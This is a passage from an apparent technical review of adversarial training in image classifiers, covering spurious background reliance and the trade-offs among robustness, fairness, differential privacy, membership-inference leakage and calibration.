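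Moayeri and colleagues first tested the models on ObjectNet, which contains photos of household objects taken in people's homes, at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Robust models kept a smaller share of their clean accuracy than standard models did. All the models had kept about the same share on ImageNet-C, where the background still matches the label, so the researchers attributed the robust models' greater loss on ObjectNet to broken spurious correlations.

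That conclusion is uncertain because ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, and robust models may handle these changes worse. The robust models' lower clean accuracy could also matter, since the standard models that Feuer and colleagues tested kept a smaller share of their accuracy on natural shifts when their clean accuracy was lower.

Two other tests changed the background more directly. ImageNet-9 sorts images into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background, taken either from its own class or from a random one. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a model relies on the background. Accuracy fell by 9.7% in relative terms for a standard ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for one adversarially trained at an l2 radius of 5.

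The Waterbirds dataset places photographs of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The team kept each network's features fixed, trained only a new final layer, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The table shows how many robust models had a larger accuracy gap between the two than the standard model of the same architecture.

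| Larger gap than the standard model | l2 training | l-infinity training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Lower clean accuracy could explain some of these gaps, because a network that recognises birds less well may rely more on the water. But it can't easily explain the difference between the norms, because the l2 and l-infinity models had similar clean accuracies at each step from the smallest radius to the largest, such as 56.1% and 54.5% for the ResNet-50s at the largest. On Waterbirds, all four l2 models trained at the two smallest radii also had larger gaps than the standard models, although their clean accuracy on ImageNet was only 2 to 4 points lower.

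In another test, Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background and compared the losses in accuracy. As the l2 training radius grew, models became less sensitive to the object relative to the background, both on a ten-class dataset and on the full 1,000 classes. With l-infinity training, this happened only on the ten-class dataset. The researchers suggest that backgrounds are weaker cues among 1,000 similar classes, so the l-infinity condition on feature size isn't met. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure the size of these features.

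The background gaps generally grew with the training radius, so a smaller radius is a simple remedy when backgrounds are likely to change, but it gives less protection against attacks. Wang, Mo and colleagues suggest that Generalist focuses better on the object, based on heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. They chose images that other methods got wrong and Generalist got right, so these examples don't show how often it avoids using the background, which a test on Waterbirds would show.

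### A spurious feature can also improve measured robustness

Some researchers have argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues built a counterexample by tinting CIFAR-10 images. They made most images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, then trained ResNet-18s without adversarial examples. The test images had the same relation between colour and class.

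Networks trained with a stronger relation were more accurate both on clean images and under attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest relations was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. The tint changed one colour channel by about 64 levels, far more than a typical attacker can undo, so it remained a reliable cue when finer cues failed.

A model's robust accuracy on data like its training data can come partly from cues that won't hold in other data. For example, if the relation between colour and class changed, the clean accuracy and robustness that depended on it would probably both fall.

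### When perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature

Moayeri and colleagues also found that some l-infinity models relied on backgrounds less than standard models did. Their theory can't explain this result because its standard model doesn't use spurious features, so adversarial training has no reliance on them to reduce. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) starts with a standard model that does use them.

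They analysed a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, varying how well each feature separates the two classes and how often the two features agree in the training data. In the test data, the features agreed only half the time. To simplify the mathematics, they trained a classifier on clean data, used it to create perturbed data and then trained a second classifier on those data.

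An even simpler classifier shows why adversarial training can either help or hurt when the test data differ from the training data. Like the one in the membership inference example, it weights each feature by the average product of its value and the label. Its two features each have a standard deviation of 1. An l-infinity perturbation of 0.25 lowers both averages by 0.25, a proportionally larger loss for the feature with the lower average. The figures below were calculated for this illustration.

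| Core and spurious centres | Agreement in training | Spurious weight ÷ core weight, before → after | Accuracy when the features disagree, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 75% | 0.50 → 0.33 | 67% → 74% |
| 2 and 1 | 100% | 0.50 → 0.43 | 91% → 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 2.00 → 2.33 | 9% → 7% |

In the first row, the spurious feature is as clear as the core one, but it is wrong a quarter of the time, so its average is only 0.5. The perturbation halves that average while reducing the core average by a quarter. In the last row, the spurious feature has the higher average, and the perturbation makes the classifier rely on it more. An l2 perturbation wouldn't change the ratio of the weights here, because it reduces both averages by the same fraction.

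Wang, Pan and Wang found the same pattern for l-infinity perturbations in their fuller analysis. When the spurious feature was only moderately reliable in training, perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test data across a wide range of settings. When it was almost always reliable, they helped only if the core feature separated the classes better. If the spurious feature was highly reliable and also separated the classes better, both l2 and l-infinity perturbations could reduce accuracy.

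Experiments on simulated data gave similar results, including when the program created new perturbations at every training step, as in ordinary adversarial training. But the analysis and experiments cover only linear classifiers with two features, and the main calculation used a very small perturbation of 0.01. Nobody has a good way to measure how well the background and the object each separate the classes in real photographs, so developers can't yet use the analysis to predict whether l-infinity training will help or hurt on their own data.

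## Does correcting one side effect make another worse?

Correcting one side effect can make another worse. Fairness constraints have made some models memorise more of their training data from weak groups, and differentially private training often widens accuracy gaps between groups. Most of this evidence, however, comes from models that were not adversarially trained. Some corrections also seem to reduce two side effects at once.

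### Can the interactions be predicted?

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how defences against one risk affect other risks and traced the interactions to overfitting and memorisation. They measured overfitting by the gap between training and test accuracy, and memorisation by the same score that Luo and Li approximated for DeMem.

The survey covers seven defences and eight risks, and found no earlier research on 14 of the 56 defence-risk pairs. It reports that adversarial training makes membership inference and reconstruction easier and widens accuracy differences between classes. Differential privacy makes both attacks harder but widens accuracy differences between groups. Fairness constraints make membership inference and adversarial attacks easier.

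Duddu and colleagues predict how a defence will affect a risk, when the two haven't been studied together, by looking for factors that matter to both, such as model size or the amount of training data. If the defence and the risk change in the same direction as a factor varies, the defence should increase the risk.

The factors often predict opposite effects. Adversarial training and membership inference have six factors in common. Two predict more leakage, including the larger gap between a robust model's behaviour on training data and on other data. The other four predict less, including the greater distance between training examples and the decision boundary. Duddu and colleagues base their prediction on the most important factor, which for membership inference is the gap in behaviour. This gives the right answer, but it is almost circular, because the attack measures that same gap.

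They tested two predictions on census data, using standard networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000:

- They predicted that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output. With ten input attributes, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 attributes, fairness training made almost no difference.
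- They predicted that publishing explanations of a model's predictions would reveal more about the make-up of its training data. Using only the explanations, an attack could tell a training set with 50% women from one with 10% women. Its accuracy was between 65% and 81% with 15 attributes, but only 50% to 60% with 35.

Both predictions were correct, but someone guessing the two directions at random would get both right a quarter of the time. The team chose these pairs because it already had the software to test them.

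The framework also leaves out much of what matters for robust models. Its eight risks don't include calibration. Its prediction method doesn't cover how adversarial training or differential privacy affects fairness, because the only common factor describes rare classes, and examples from a rare class may not belong to a minority group.

### Does helping a weak group expose its members?

A model can become more accurate on the training data of a group it performs poorly on by learning better features or by memorising the examples. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained models under equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups for people with the same true label. The table shows results for the least accurate subgroup in two experiments, one with a neural network on synthetic data and one with decision trees on law-school records.

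| Percent | Synthetic, ordinary | Synthetic, constrained | Law school, ordinary | Law school, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 47.8 | 81.2 | 43.4 | 54.3 |
| Test accuracy | 41.6 | 53.8 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| Membership attack accuracy | 60.7 | 68.3 | 71.1 | 81.8 |

On the law-school data, the constraint raised training accuracy by 11 points but test accuracy by only one, so nearly all the training improvement was memorisation. More complex models leaked more. The constraint raised the attack's accuracy from 87% to 96% with trees 15 levels deep, but only from 56% to 58% with trees 5 levels deep.

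The figures for the synthetic data probably overstate the leakage. The subgroup had only about 25 training and 25 test records, and Chang and Shokri chose the attack's threshold knowing which were which. If they chose it separately for each model, the best threshold would classify about 58% of the records correctly even if the model treated both sets alike. For the law-school subgroup, which had about 225 records of each kind, it would classify only 53% correctly, so the choice of threshold can't explain the result there.

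The way a method achieves fairness also matters. Adjusting the synthetic model's predictions after training, instead of constraining training, lowered the attack's accuracy on the weak subgroup from 64% to 55%. But it equalised error rates mainly by reducing test accuracy on another subgroup from 85% to 48%.

### Why did another study find less leakage?

In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that fairness training reduced leakage. They trained networks to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, with nine times as many images of one gender as of the other. They reduced the bias with fair mixup, which trains on blends of images from the two groups. The difference in error rates between the groups fell from 22 points to 6, and the accuracy of a membership attack fell from 59.8% to 53.2%. Four other types of fairness method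 also reduced the attack's accuracy.

The two studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues averaged the attack's success over the whole dataset and attributed the fall mainly to lower confidence on most of the training data. That average could fall even if leakage rose for a small minority. Fair mixup also raised the smile classifier's test accuracy from 87.6% to 90.5%, so it may have reduced overfitting as well as bias.

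The benefit disappeared when an attacker could query the model both before and after the correction. Combining the two sets of predictions raised the attack's accuracy to 60.6%, slightly above its accuracy against the original model. An attacker could do this by recording a service's predictions before and after an update. The same risk may arise when developers fine-tune a published robust network to help its weakest class, because both versions may then be available. This is a conjecture.

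*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage separately for each subgroup under five fairness methods, using tabular data such as bank and court records. The fairness methods did not always increase leakage, and the effect depended on the model, the method and the size of the subgroup. One method that reduced the risk for some subgroups enforces fairness during training, as Chang and Shokri's main method does.

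### Are small groups more exposed?

Minority subgroups leaked more in all the datasets that Suleymanov and colleagues tested. They explain this by estimating how much a training record changes the model's score for that same record:

$$\Delta_i\approx\frac{1}{n_g}\,\nabla s(x_i)^{\top}H_g^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i)$$

Here n_g is the number of training records in the group, s is the model's score, ℓ is the loss and H_g is the curvature of the group's loss. Other things being equal, a record in a group of 50 changes its own score 100 times as much as a record in a group of 5,000 does.

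Part of the measured difference may be an artefact. Two of their three attacks use the threshold that works best on the data under attack, which exaggerates leakage most in small groups. Repeating a biased measurement doesn't remove the bias, so the small variation over 20 runs doesn't rule out a statistical artefact, although they argue that it does. They also cite Kulynych and colleagues, who link a subgroup's vulnerability to the generalisation gap within that subgroup. By this account, a large group can also be vulnerable if the model generalises badly to it.

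Judging by the formula, extra weight may increase leakage most for classes that share many features, such as cats and dogs. The formula assumes that each group has its own model parameters. In that case, multiplying the group's loss by a weight w multiplies both the gradient and the curvature by w, so w cancels out of each record's influence. If the group instead shares its parameters with much larger groups, the curvature hardly changes, and each record's influence can grow by a factor of up to w.

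Adversarially trained networks leak more about some classes than others, even when the classes are the same size. For example, Song and colleagues' strongest attack did much better on cats than on cars. Giving the cat class more weight might widen that difference, especially if the network already fits nearly all its training images. But DeMem, which gives more weight to examples with above-average loss, reduced average leakage from PGD-trained networks. Giving hard examples more weight therefore doesn't necessarily increase leakage overall, although it could still have risen for some classes.

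### How does private training widen accuracy gaps?

DP-SGD often widens the accuracy gap between groups, which Cresswell attributes mainly to clipping. The model does worse on a rare or difficult group, so that group's examples have higher loss and larger gradients. In ordinary training, those larger gradients partly make up for the group's small size, but DP-SGD clips them.

Suppose 90 easy examples each pull the decision boundary one way with a gradient of length 1, and 10 hard examples each pull it the other way with a gradient of length 9. These pulls cancel, so the boundary stays where it is. If the program clips every gradient to a length of 1, the easy examples together pull nine times as hard as the hard ones, and the boundary moves towards the hard group.

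In Bu and Zhang's analysis, the same boundary shift makes a private classifier more robust on average. It could therefore improve average robustness while harming the more difficult class.

Privacy noise adds to the problem. Suleymanov and colleagues argue that the signal a model gets from a group grows with the square root of the group's size, while the noise is the same for every group. A group a hundredth the size of another would therefore give a signal a tenth as strong. In their experiments, private training left some subgroups with acceptable accuracy but reduced others, often underrepresented ones, to near-random accuracy.

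Combining private and adversarial training might widen the gap further. Adversarial examples from weak classes tend to have a high loss, so clipping should shorten their gradients most. None of the experiments above tests this directly.

Class weights are also harder to use with DP-SGD. If an example's gradient is already longer than the clipping threshold, tripling the example's loss has no effect, because clipping brings the gradient back to the same length. Applying the weight after clipping would work, but the same privacy guarantee would then require three times as much noise.

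### What happens to confidence?

Temperature scaling is the safest of the corrections here because it leaves every predicted label unchanged. It therefore can't change the accuracy gap between classes or help an attack that uses only labels.

Changing the training labels to reduce bias between classes can also affect calibration. One version of the anti-bias soft labels had targets of 65% for easy classes and 95% for hard ones. A network that matched these targets and was right on 94% of cars and 65% of cats would be 29 points underconfident on cars and 30 points overconfident on cats. A single temperature couldn't correct both. Real networks won't match their targets exactly, so calibration would have to be measured for each class.

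How these labels affect leakage is also conjecture. Sharper targets could expose the cat training images by making the network more confident on them, while softer targets could protect the car images. Removing the most exposed images from the training set may only expose others, because earlier research that Duddu and colleagues cite found that models retrained without their most memorised records memorised different ones.

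Cresswell reports that the clipping used in private training also causes miscalibration, which makes conformal prediction sets larger. Developers can equalise coverage across groups by fitting a separate threshold for each, but this also tends to enlarge the sets. People are more accurate with smaller sets, so the groups with the largest sets may benefit least.

### The pairs compared

The table marks whether researchers measured each effect on adversarially trained models, measured it only on standard ones or have yet to test it.

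| Correction | Effect on another property | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraint during training | More leakage from the weakest subgroup | Chang and Shokri | Standard models only |
| Fairness training | Less leakage on average | Tian and colleagues | Standard models only |
| Fairness training, with the old model also available | More leakage on average | Tian and colleagues | Standard models only |
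| More weight on weak classes in adversarial training | More leakage from those classes | Inferred from fairness constraints | Conjectured |
| More weight on high-loss examples (DeMem) | Less leakage on average | Luo and Li | Adversarially trained models |
| DP-SGD | Wider accuracy gaps between groups | Suleymanov and colleagues, Cresswell | Standard models only |
| DP-SGD with adversarial training | Still wider class gaps | Inferred from clipping | Conjectured |
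| DP-SGD | Worse calibration | Cresswell | Standard models only |
| Softer labels for easy classes | Smaller class gap | Zhao and colleagues | Adversarially trained models |
| Softer labels for easy classes | Uneven calibration and leakage across classes | Inferred from the training targets | Conjectured |

### The case for measuring everything together

Cresswell argues that researchers can't make a model trustworthy by adding one correction after another. He considered five goals (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and reliable uncertainty estimates) and found that, in every pair, improving either one can harm the other. He recommends that developers rank their goals before training, then measure all of them after each change.

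His review deliberately leaves out helpful interactions, so it shows that conflicts occur in many places but not how often a correction causes one. Duddu and colleagues found a helpful interaction, in which fairness training made records harder to reconstruct when there were few attributes.

Croce and colleagues measured class gaps, calibration and privacy leakage across the same collection of robust models. But they compared finished models from different teams, so their results can't show how correcting one of these properties affects the other two.
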